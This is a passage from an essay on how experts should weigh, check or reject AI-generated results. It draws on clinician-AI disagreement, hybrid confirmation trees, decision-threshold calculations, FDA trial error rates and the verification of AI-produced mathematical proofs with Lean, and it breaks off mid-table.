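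The 97% also has to be the system's accuracy on outputs like the one in dispute. GPT-6 Astra got 7 of 10 proofs right in October's First Proof test, which corresponds to a weight of 0.8. If a referee who is right 90% of the time rejects one of its proofs, the chance that the proof is correct falls to about 21%. A specialist who deferred to the model because of its excellent record on easier questions would be using the wrong weight.

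### Doctors who disagree with AI systems

Medical ethicists have had much the same argument about diagnosis and treatment. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) sort the proposals into deferring to the system, overruling it and asking another doctor, and test each on an invented patient. The patient is 75, with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of kidney disease and bleeding from the gut. An AI system with a record comparable to that of human doctors recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor would rather give none and monitor the patient closely. Untreated clots in the lung can kill, but blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and guidelines don't settle what to do about a clot this small.

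Supporters of deference argue that doctors' duty to form accurate beliefs requires them to follow a system that knows more than they do. Pozzi and colleagues answer that researchers often exaggerate how accurate medical AI is, and that the doctor and the system know different things. For example, the system can compare a patient with many similar ones, but the doctor may have heard the patient describe a bad experience with blood thinners and explain why they are afraid of taking them again. Patients can also reasonably differ about which risk they would rather run, so accuracy isn't the only consideration.

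Official guidelines tend to favor giving people the power to overrule AI systems. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse an output. But such rules rarely specify when to use that power, and people can use it badly. Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, which seriously injured five people after someone overruled a computerized safety system. They also object that a choice between obeying and overruling leaves out the options in between. Here, the doctor might consider the system's advice and decide to prescribe a shorter course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed at first.

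Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed the third approach in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021). Under their "rule of disagreement", a physician whose diagnosis conflicts with the system's must get a second opinion from another physician. They argue that two doctors can explain themselves to each other and share responsibility for the decision, which a doctor and an AI system can't do on equal terms. In a summary of the paper, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they admit that a physician might be tempted to look at the system's diagnosis first, then work backward to justify it. They suggest technical safeguards against this, such as a system that only reacts to the physician's diagnosis.

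The rule has some practical problems. There may not be time to consult a second doctor when a patient has a clot in the lung. The second doctor might also recommend a third treatment, and may well have the same blind spots as the first. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, object to how the rule treats agreement, arguing that a doctor who agrees with an AI system has as much to justify as one who doesn't. The possibility of shared errors supports their argument, since a doctor and a system that learned from the same flawed records can agree on the same mistake without anyone asking for a second opinion.

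Pozzi and colleagues conclude that doctors shouldn't always try to eliminate a disagreement with an AI, because it can prompt them to think again. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma also ask whether patients should hear about the disagreement and how much their preferences should count. These are good points about treatment, where both recommendations may be defensible. They apply less well to questions with one right answer, such as whether a patient has a clot or whether every step of a proof follows. An expert who disputes the AI's answer to such a question needs a way to find out which answer is right.

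### A second person to break the tie

The *hybrid confirmation tree* turns the second-opinion rule into a fixed procedure. A person and an AI system judge the same case separately. If they agree, their verdict is final. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI output decides the case.

When all three judge independently, the procedure's accuracy is

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*

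where *h* is each person's accuracy and *m* is the system's. The first term covers cases in which the first person and the system are both right. The other two cover disputes that the second person settles correctly. With 90% experts and a 97% system, the result is 98.5%, which is better than the system alone, and only about one case in eight needs a second expert.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI system's advice and then decides. They simulated the tree in each of ten datasets by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI help and working out what each pair and the system would have decided. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall, though the gain for beer reviews was a negligible 0.3 points. It needed a tiebreaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending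 on the dataset.

The tree did better because, as the previous section described, people mostly stood by their first judgment whether or not the advice was right. When the system was right and the first person wrong, tiebreakers reached the system's answer 71% of the time, about twice the rate at which people who saw the advice switched to it. But when the system was wrong, the tree did worse, because tiebreakers rejected the system's answer in only 47% of disputes, far less often than people defending their own first judgment. Cases that mislead an AI system apparently tend to mislead people too. The tree did better overall because the systems were right much more often than wrong, so with a poor system it could easily have done worse.

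Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with AI advice that came with explanations, in 16 experimental conditions. The tree was clearly better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. In all three of the worse cases, the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, which people could do only 51% of the time without help, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people also did better with AI advice than in a tree whose tiebreaker came from the least accurate third of participants.

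A companion study, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), supports the preemptionists. It tested the procedure on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The procedure beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI system alone did better than the procedure in all six datasets. Anyone who cared only about accuracy would have done best to follow the system every time, as the track-record argument implies.

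The idealized formula is too optimistic because people's errors are not independent. In five of the six datasets, people's verdicts resembled one another's more than they resembled the system's. If the two 90% experts from the earlier example share half their verdicts, the second confirms more of the first one's mistakes, and the tree's accuracy drops from 98.5% to 94.2%, below the system's 97%.

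Unconventional outputs probably make this worse. The cases in these datasets were mostly ordinary, such as photographs of moles. An unconventional output surprises an expert because of what specialists in the field have learned to expect, and a second expert from the same field has learned to expect the same things. Two experts who had been taught that Girsanov's theorem was useless for Problem 5 might have rejected 5A without finding a mistake, and the second rejection would have added little evidence against it.

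A less expert second opinion can therefore be more useful if it is independent. Replacing the second expert with someone from a neighboring field who is right only 80% of the time, but whose errors are unrelated to the first expert's, raises the tree's accuracy from 94.2% to 97.2%. That is barely better than the system alone, but the more accurate colleague with the same training made the result worse.

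## What each error costs and when to accept, check or reject

Every check uses resources, such as a second expert's time. Whether an AI output is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be correct, how valuable it would be if correct and how much damage it would do if wrong. With even rough figures for these, an expert can calculate the *thresholds*, the probabilities at which the best action changes.

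### Deriving the thresholds

Let *p* be the expert's probability that the output is correct, after allowing for the base rate and any doubts about this particular output. Let *B* be the gain from accepting a correct output, *C* the harm from accepting a wrong one, and *k* the loss from checking. Rejecting counts as zero, so rejecting a correct output forgoes *B*. *B*, *C* and *k* share one unit, such as hours, dollars or years of healthy life.

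An expert who accepts without checking gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. The average result is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is better than rejecting when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

Now suppose the expert can run a check that never makes a mistake, and accepts the output only if it passes. The expert pays *k* whatever happens and gains *B* if the output is correct, for an average of *pB* − *k*. Checking therefore beats rejecting when

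*p* > *k*/*B*

Compared with accepting unchecked, the check prevents a harm of *C* whenever the output is wrong. That is worth paying for when (1 − *p*)*C* exceeds *k*, which means

*p* < 1 − *k*/*C*

The expert should reject an output that falls below the lower of these two limits, accept one above the upper limit and check one in between. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this approach in 1980 for doctors deciding whether to withhold a treatment, give it immediately or run a test first.

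Suppose that *B* is 100, *C* is 400 and *k* is 4. Accepting an output unchecked is better than rejecting it only if the output is more than 80% likely to be correct. Checking is better than rejecting if that probability is above 4%, and better than unchecked acceptance if it is below 99%. Checking remains the best choice for some range of probabilities unless *k* rises above *BC*/(*B* + *C*), which is 80 here.

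An output with a 5% chance of being correct can still be worth checking. Suppose each check costs 4 and a correct output is worth 100. A hundred checks would then cost 400 and find, on average, five correct outputs worth 500 in total. A low base rate can therefore be a good reason to doubt an output without being a good reason to reject it unchecked.

The cost *k* of checking an output should include the value of whatever else the expert could have done with the time. An expert with many outputs and one free afternoon can't check everything above the threshold, and should start with the outputs that offer the most expected gain per hour. A proof that has a 5% chance of being correct, would be worth 1,000 if it were, and takes two hours to check has an expected gain of 25 per hour. A routine lemma that has a 60% chance of being correct, would be worth 20, and takes one hour to check has an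 expected gain of only 12 per hour, so the expert should check the proof first.

### Checks that make mistakes

Real checks are less reliable. Suppose that a check passes 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. Its average result is now 90*p* − 20(1 − *p*) − 4, and it beats rejecting only when *p* is above about 22%. In general, if a check passes a share *s* of correct outputs and a share *f* of wrong ones, the lower threshold is

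*p* > (*k* + *fC*)/(*sB* + *fC*)

Most of the jump from 4% to 22% comes from wrong outputs that pass the check. If 100 outputs each have a 5% chance of being correct, an average of 4.5 correct ones and 4.75 wrong ones would pass, for a gain of 450 and a loss of 1,900. With these numbers, even a free check would be useless for outputs with less than an 18% chance of being correct, because those that passed would still have less than the 80% chance needed for acceptance.

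Adding a second check of the same quality reduces the lower threshold from 22% to about 7%, provided its mistakes are independent of the first one's. The expert runs the second check only on outputs that pass the first, and accepts only those that pass both. With a single check, the upper threshold is about 96% instead of 99%, because the check wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct outputs.

These thresholds can be applied to the expert in the earlier 1,000-output example, who doubted 90% of wrong outputs and 40% of correct ones.

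| Base rate | Chance that a doubted output is correct | Best action | Chance that an undoubted output is correct | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3% | Reject | 24% | Check |
| 50% | 31% | Check | 86% | Check |
| 90% | 80% | Check | 98% | Accept |

At the 5% base rate, the expert is right to reject the outputs they doubt. The mistake is accepting the plausible ones without checking them, which loses an average of 280 on each. Once half of all outputs are correct, rejection is no longer the best response to anything in the table.

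The 2.3% case also depends on *B*. If a correct output were worth 200 instead of 100, a perfect check costing 4 would be worth running even on the doubted outputs.

### Reversible errors and recurring chances

The harm from a false acceptance depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from its large mathematics release because of a sign error. All three relied on the same supporting construction, which the error invalidated, according to the survey of formal mathematics by Jiang and colleagues. If nobody had built on those papers, the damage was mostly wasted reading. By contrast, a doctor who gives blood thinners to the wrong patient can stop the drug but can't reverse a bleed in the brain.

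Good records can make an error easier to undo. Jiang and colleagues' Ansatz system stores each accepted claim with the claims its proof relies on, so withdrawing a claim also removes everything recorded as depending on it. This lowers *C* for each claim it accepts, but doesn't help with unrecorded dependencies or with readers who used the claim elsewhere.

False rejections can be reversible too. GPT-6 Astra reached the same answer about coloring infinite networks in all six of its attempts, so a mathematician who rejected the first proof could have got another by running the model again. The only loss would be the delay. If this lowers *B* from 100 to 20, even a perfect check costing 4 is worthwhile only when the output has more than a 20% chance of being right. But a patient whose cancer is treatable this month may not get a second chance, and then *B* is the full value of the treatment.

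An expert may therefore need more confidence in an output for one use than for another. A mathematician might reasonably spend a week trying to extend an AI-generated lemma that is 60% likely to be true, since the worst outcome is a lost week. Publishing a theorem that depends on the lemma would require more confidence.

### First Proof's penalty for wrong answers

The person who produces an output often leaves the work of checking it to others. According to First Proof, GPT-6 Astra's ten answers in October's test cost $36, or $3.60 each. Thirty reviewers then met for two days to grade at most 45 submissions from five systems. If they all worked both days, that is more than a day of expert time per answer. Some systems cost much more to run. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences put the UCLA system's computing bill for the previous test at nearly $4,800. But reviewers still have to check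 the answers, and bad writing adds to their work. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

The organizers responded by penalizing mistakes. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a submission needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. Jiang and colleagues explain that wrong solutions could score below zero, while blank answers and partial results that the system acknowledged as partial scored zero. The penalty was meant to make a system submit nothing when it would otherwise have submitted something wrong. Referees scored correctness separately from exposition and attribution, so a proof didn't lose correctness marks for bad writing.

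If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, then *B* equals *C*, and a system maximizes its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. Without the penalty, it should answer every time. A penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) times the reward makes answering worthwhile only above confidence *t*. A user who needs 80% confidence, as in the example with *B* = 100 and *C* = 400, would want the penalty to be 4 times the reward.

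The size of the penalty for wrong answers can change which system looks better. MerLean got four problems right and six wrong, while Siege got three right and two wrong and declined the rest. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, MerLean would score −2, Siege 1, GPT-6 Astra 4 and ProofCouncil 8. If each wrong answer lost 4 points, only ProofCouncil would stay above zero. The referees' actual scores were less extreme, but the calculation shows that a count of correct answers is a poor guide for somebody who bears the consequences of the wrong ones.

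The new scoring also separates failures that the editors graded the same in June, when the five admittedly partial submissions got the same grade as 4C, which contained an invented theorem. Anyone relying on the proofs would much prefer the admittedly partial ones, because they wouldn't have to spend a day looking for the gap.

### How strict a drug trial should be

Medical regulators have been choosing between the same two errors, false acceptance and false rejection, for decades. Statisticians call approving an ineffective drug a Type I error and rejecting an effective one a Type II error. Before approving a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally wants a trial result so strong that an ineffective drug would produce it no more than 2.5% of the time. This 2.5% corresponds to *f*, the share of wrong outputs that pass a check, not to the share of approved drugs that don't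 work.

The FDA's critics have often complained that this standard is too strict. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what it should be for different diseases. They point out that medicine took its usual error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Wrongly discarding a good batch of products does far less harm than withholding a drug that would have saved lives.

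Montazerhodjat and Lo weighted each error mainly by its harm to health, using data from a 2010 study of how much illness and death each disease causes in the United States. They counted harm to patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial and to everyone the decision affects afterward, so a drug for 100,000 people justifies a larger trial than a drug for 10,000. They then chose the trial's size and pass mark together to minimize the total expected harm. They did this for 25 of the 30 leading causes of death, including these four.

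| Disease | Best false-acceptance rate | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 2.5% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 2.5% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The journal version of the paper (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) instead gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual standard is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

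The patients' prognosis helps justify the pancreatic figure. Only about 1% of those with the most advanced stage survived for five years, so an ineffective drug would do them little harm compared with the good an effective one could do. Suppose that researchers test 200 drugs, half of which work. A trial that detects 80% of effective drugs and passes 2.5% of useless ones would approve 80 effective drugs and two or three useless ones. A looser trial that detects 90% and passes 27.9% would approve 90 effective drugs and about 28 useless ones. Approving 10 more effective drugs and about 25 more useless ones is worthwhile only if missing an effective drug does at least two and a half times as much harm as approving a useless one, which is probably true for a disease that kills nearly everybody.

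The calculation assumes that ineffective drugs have side effects, though they may not, and this assumption makes the recommended standards stricter. But a looser standard might encourage companies to put weaker drugs into trials, which would lower the base rate. Similarly, if experts became known for accepting AI outputs easily, people might send them weaker ones.

Patients and companies may also disagree about how bad each error is. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that someone dying of pancreatic cancer may care less about side effects than a drug company whose shareholders would pay for the lawsuits. Their method doesn't settle whose view should count, but whoever uses it to set a standard has to state openly how much weight they give each error. It can also be used in reverse, to work out how heavily a regulator must be weighting each error for an existing standard to make sense.

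The FDA still seems to start from the false-acceptance rate. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a statistics blog post, reports on the agency's new guidance for trials that combine their results with prior information. The first design approach in the guidance is to calibrate these trials to the Type I error rate, which the post calls not encouraging.

### Errors that nobody sees

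One explanation for excessive strictness is that people are blamed far more for accepting something bad than for rejecting something good. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market foundation, argues that newspapers can identify some of the people harmed by a bad drug, while those who die because a good drug never reached them lie in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, says that fear of blame for approved products has made the FDA too cautious.

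Both cite Montazerhodjat and Lo in support, but their results only partly agree. Montazerhodjat and Lo find the 2.5% standard too lenient for prostate cancer, which would not be the case if fear of blame made the FDA too strict across the board. They also describe criticism of regulators that ignores the severity of the disease as "uninformed and vacuous". The point about incentives is still plausible, since an official who approves a harmful drug can expect to be blamed for it.

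False acceptances of AI outputs are easy to trace in the same way. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had actually found existing papers that Bloom, who keeps the Erdős catalog, didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", Weil deleted it, and the head of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. It did little harm to mathematics, but a SiliconANGLE article about newer results still mentioned it ten months later.

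False rejections become known mainly when somebody else accepts the work, as happened with the Fermi paper that *Nature* turned down. A mathematician who had ignored ten correct proofs would have had no mistaken endorsement to delete. Experts who hear about only one kind of error tend to guard against that kind, much as the weaker judges in the bail study did after a release that went badly.

This gap in blame can make dismissal rational for the expert and wasteful for everyone else. Suppose an expert takes all the blame for a false acceptance but receives only a tenth of the benefit from a correct output. For the expert, *B* is then 10 instead of 100, while *C* is still 400 and *k* is still 4. Unchecked acceptance now requires a probability of almost 98%, and even a perfect check isn't worth the expert's time below 40%. For everyone together, the same check is worthwhile from 4%. The expert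 would therefore be rational to reject an output with a one in three chance of being correct without checking it.

A hospital or journal can narrow the gap by paying for checks, or by crediting people who find correct outputs that others had dismissed. Telling experts to be more open-minded would probably achieve less, because their incentives would stay the same.

### When the possible harm has no limit

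*C* has no upper limit in the formulas. A wrong lemma wastes some time, but a very capable AI system might write control software for a power grid or design a medical treatment that spreads from person to person. An error in either could kill a great many people before anyone found it. This is an argument for rejecting every output of such a system that experts don't fully understand. As *C* grows, the threshold for unchecked acceptance approaches 100%. A fallible check doesn't help, because its lower threshold also approaches 100% if even a tiny share of wrong outputs can pass. If *C* is unlimited, experts would have to be certain that an output is correct before accepting it.

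Taken literally, that argument would rule out human work as well. A human engineer's control software also has some chance of failing disastrously, and nobody can reduce that chance to zero. Rejection also harms people. Montazerhodjat and Lo observe that a regulator could eliminate false acceptances by rejecting every drug, but patients who needed the effective ones would suffer. A rejected treatment might have stopped an epidemic. If the possible losses from accepting and rejecting are both unlimited, the formula gives no threshold, because infinity divided by infinity is undefined.

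When the values are finite, each side can be right in some cases. The table below keeps *B* at 100 and uses the same check as before, which costs 4 and passes 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones.

| Chance that the output is correct | Accepting unchecked beats rejecting if *C* is below | Checking beats rejecting if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 350 |
| 50% | 100 | 1,640 |
| 90% | 900 | 15,400 |
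| 99% | 9,900 | 170,200 |

An output with an even chance of being correct is worth checking if an accepted error would do at most about 16 times as much harm as a correct output would do good. Most lemmas and many software patches are probably well within that limit. For the power grid, the ratio *C* might be 1,000,000, so an expert relying on this check should reject the output even if it has a 99% chance of being correct.

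But a better check can change that verdict. The lower threshold for a perfect check is *k*/*B*, which doesn't depend on *C*. Very large potential harm is therefore a reason to demand a more reliable check before acting on an output, but usually not a reason to refuse to examine it. The exception is a check that is itself dangerous, such as testing unknown software on a live power grid. Part of *C* then belongs in *k*, and the expert needs a safer test.

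The formula also shows how reliable the check must be. If *C* is 1,000,000 and the output has a 90% chance of being correct, checking is better than rejecting only if the check passes fewer than about one in 1,300 wrong outputs. An ordinary second opinion is far less reliable than that, since tiebreakers in the hybrid confirmation trees sided with a mistaken AI system more than half the time.

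## Choosing a check and knowing what it settles

An expert who decides to check an output has to choose how. A referee can read a proof line by line, a computer can verify a formal version of it, or a colleague can spend an hour looking for one fatal mistake. These checks take very different amounts of work and miss different errors. In October 2026, mathematicians had to choose among them for hundreds of surprising results at once.

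### OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, with the company as sole author. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an unreleased model produced the results, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Xiaolei Wu describes opening the group theory section and finding almost every major open problem in the field.

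OpenAI's announcement says, without giving a number, that "many" of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, reports that as of October 9 OpenAI had formalized 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, by its own count. The total was 722 until October 7, when OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts affected by the sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports.

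Sources differ slightly on how many manuscripts were corrected. Signal Desk reports more than a dozen revisions by October 8. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), a skeptical paper about one of the claims, reports 12 corrections as of October 14. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts within days of the release.

On these figures, OpenAI withdrew 0.4% of the manuscripts and corrected about 2%. But those percentages cover only the errors people found in the first week or so, when hardly anyone had read the manuscripts. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, used an AI system to examine 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem. The system found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them. This suggests that a short list of corrections mostly reflects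 how little checking has been done. The mistakes are not evidence that the theorems were false, because the main conclusions survived revision.

None of these counts separates the formalized manuscripts from the others, so they don't show whether the formalized ones had fewer errors. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the release, records a warning in OpenAI's own notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A construction with a fatal sign error should not pass Lean, so the three withdrawn manuscripts were presumably unformalized.

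### Five checks compared

| Check | What it takes | What it catches well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line refereeing | Days or weeks of a specialist's time | Gaps, misused theorems, invented citations | Slips in long calculations, and mistakes that the whole field makes |
| Formal verification | A formal version of the statement and of every step | Any invalid step | A formal statement that differs from the claim |
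| Reproduction | The code or data, or an independent second attempt | Wrong calculations and results due to luck | Mistakes built into the method |
| Small reversible trial | A way to use the output briefly and undo it | Failures that appear quickly | Rare, slow or tiny effects |
| Search for one decisive error | Minutes or hours | Broken steps that the searcher knows how to recognize | Whatever the searcher doesn't think of |

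Refereeing is the most flexible of these, because a referee can notice almost any kind of problem, but it is slow. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts run to 200 pages, and the geometer Henry Wilton estimated in the Proofs and Prompts collection that it would take months to go through the ones he cared about. Bad writing slows refereeing further. Brendan Hassett of Brown University found that the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read.

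Long calculations are particularly hard to referee. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the most prominent problems in the release. One topology result rests on about 1,700 lines of calculation. Several steps determine a quantity only up to a nonzero factor, but a later test depends on that quantity's sign. A tired referee could easily miss an error there.

That manuscript is also hard to reproduce, because part of its argument requires solving a system with 23,384 unknowns and OpenAI supplied no code for it. Another manuscript, on a prediction about chains of quantum magnets, comes with a Python program that anyone can rerun. Rerunning it would reveal a misreported answer but not an error in the program's formulas, so a mathematician with serious doubts should write a new program. A second proof from a model can also repeat the first one's mistake, especially if it uses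 the same argument. The six runs in which GPT-6 Astra reached the same answer about coloring infinite networks are convincing partly because they seem to contain three different arguments.

A reversible trial suits outputs that can be put to use. A software team can install an AI-written patch on a few machines and remove it if they crash, though a week without crashes is little evidence about whether the patch opened a security hole. Trials are nearly useless for some mathematical results. One of OpenAI's manuscripts gives a faster Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing. On the rough figures in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), it would save less than a trillionth of the work for a trillion data points, ignoring overheads. No timing experiment could detect so small a saving, so only a proof can establish it.

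A search for one decisive error differs from the other checks because one of its results settles much more than the other. If the expert finds a real error that invalidates the argument, they have refuted the proof and can stop. If they find nothing, the proof may still be wrong somewhere else.

### What a Lean certificate proves

Lean checks a proof by confirming that every step follows from a few axioms and earlier steps under fixed logical rules. If the proof has no gaps and adds no extra axioms, the formal statement at the end is a theorem, no matter how strange the method is, how the proof's author performed on other problems or how unlikely the result seemed.

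Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many primes are followed by another prime just 2 larger. A formal version might say that for infinitely many primes *p*, with *q* the next prime, *q* − *p* ≤ 2. If a mathematician accidentally types *p* − *q* instead, the condition holds for every prime, because Lean's whole-number subtraction gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. Lean would then correctly certify a proof, but only of Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

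Such mistakes are common even among careful people. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team wrote formal versions of 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal and reviewed them by hand. Repeated AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another seven cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false as written. The paper also notes that a separate collection of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 fixes by October 2, 2026.

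OpenAI's release raises the same problem. Xie labeled 19 of the 38 prominent problems as having their main result formalized, and judged the formal statement faithful in 17 of them. For the other two, Xie had inspected only part of what Lean covered. Xie made these assessments by reading the text, with an AI model doing much of the reading, and did not run Lean. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects, but to measure the structure of the proofs, not to test their statements.

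A large Lean project can also leave the main claim unverified. Xie lists more than a thousand Lean files for OpenAI's work on the ionization conjecture, a proposed limit on how many extra electrons an atom can hold. They all concern companion results, and the headline theorem has no formal proof.

Comparing a formal statement with the informal one is harder for some results than for others. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and its formal statement takes only a few lines once that function is defined. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the Lean proof released in November 2026 reportedly has about 17 million lines. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow has a much shorter proof, about 230,000 lines, but the same paper reports a dispute over whether the result's formal statement captures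 the informal one. The length of a formal proof is therefore a poor guide to how much work remains for people.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that helps with the comparison by linking each formal statement to the sentence it represents in the original paper and listing every condition the tool added. The original paper's author can then confirm the matches, which is much less work than checking the proofs.

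Formalization used to take too long for most research. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) say in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that it can take months or years of expert effort even with AI help. They propose a substitute that takes less effort. A language model rewrites the proof in ordinary language as short blocks, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, then checks each block separately. In one example, a block had turned "the set cannot contain both *d* and −*d*" into the much stronger claim that all the set's nonzero members have the same sign. This method catches more errors than asking a model to judge the whole proof, but it doesn't guarantee that the proof is correct, because the model can still misjudge a block or rewrite the argument incorrectly.

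But AI provers are making full formalization easier. By October 2, they had produced formal proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. It is therefore increasingly reasonable to ask anyone who wants an important proof accepted to supply a Lean version.

### Truth, understanding and value

A certificate can leave an expert certain that a theorem is true and baffled about why. Mathematicians disagree about how much that matters.

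Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that a certificate is a poor substitute for human skepticism. The proof assistant Lean does mechanize one part of skepticism, the refusal to accept a step without justification. But doubting a claim also teaches the doubter something. Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries and fails to picture a third point comes to see why the claim is true. A reader who only receives a certificate doesn't gain that understanding. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority, and would not claim to know them without having studied the proofs.

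*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, a 1979 paper by the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, describes a proof as a message. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to each other, simplifying it and using it elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were criticizing efforts to prove computer programs correct with long formal arguments that nobody would want to read. They considered an unread proof to be noise because it has been through none of the processes that make proofs believable.

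Aaronson's response to OpenAI's release suggests the opposite. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson wrote that "we're pretty sure that it's a proof" because it had a Lean certificate, though he acknowledged that apparently no human had yet understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture for years, found the manuscript almost impossible to read without AI help. She called its central construction "some alien craziness" and complained that the manuscript cited earlier work without discussing why that work could be used despite known impossibility results.

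This paper appeared to conflict with an impossibility result, which was one of the warning signs Aaronson listed in 2008. A specialist with no certificate to check could reasonably have stopped reading there, and would have wrongly rejected one of the most important results in the field.

Aaronson's position is the strongest on the narrow question of truth. When DeMillo and Lipton wrote, an unread formal proof might well have been wrong, and the only way to check it was to read it. Lean now checks every line, so people need to read only the statement and its definitions. Trusting Lean is an appeal to authority, as Friedman says, but so is trusting a referee, and referees make far more mistakes. Friedman's argument gives no reason to reject a verified theorem.

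The older argument still holds for understanding. In a Quanta Magazine article about a different AI-assisted proof, Abouzaid said a formal version was making mathematicians confident in the statement, but the effort to digest the proof had "just begun". Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, compares this to chess programs, which beat grandmasters although nobody can find the chess insight in their numbers. Formal proofs may not help readers understand much either. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's Lean proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% of those in Lean's main human-written library. Intermediate claims normally help a reader follow an argument, so many of OpenAI's seem to be clutter.

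We therefore need a separate check for whether people understand a proof, and the natural one is whether somebody can explain it or do something new with it. In *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), four mathematicians invited the whole community to help rewrite OpenAI's manuscripts so that people can follow them. Xie reports using a lemma from a manuscript about three-layer logic circuits to prove a similar result for circuits of any fixed depth.

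Experts may also doubt that a result is valuable. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expected mathematicians who understood the ideas to find some. Others in the Proofs and Prompts collection were already hearing colleagues say that the solved problems weren't so important. Those colleagues may be right about some of the problems, but a theorem can be unimportant and still be true. Experts who reject an AI proof should say whether they think it is wrong, unintelligible or not worth having, because a Lean certificate can only address the objection that it is wrong.

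### Checking one proposed error at a time

Most AI outputs have no formal version, and there are too many for experts to read. Nie and colleagues wanted to use AI models to discard wrong solutions before human review, while losing almost none of the correct ones. They call this *one-sided verification*. The user sets a limit on false rejections, such as 5% of correct solutions, and the system rejects as many wrong solutions as it can within that limit.

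Their method relies on the idea that judging a proposed error is easier than finding one. A model first looks for errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter, with the full text always available. It then judges separately whether each proposed error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats each judgment 16 times, and the solution fails if the model judges any one error serious often enough.

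Nie and colleagues compared this with asking for a verdict on the whole solution, either once or by a vote of 16. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the judge to solve. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rejected on research problems from First Proof. Humans had graded these solutions.

| Limit on false rejections | One verdict on the whole solution | Vote of 16 verdicts | Each proposed error checked | Each error checked, after extra training |
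|---|---|---|---|---|
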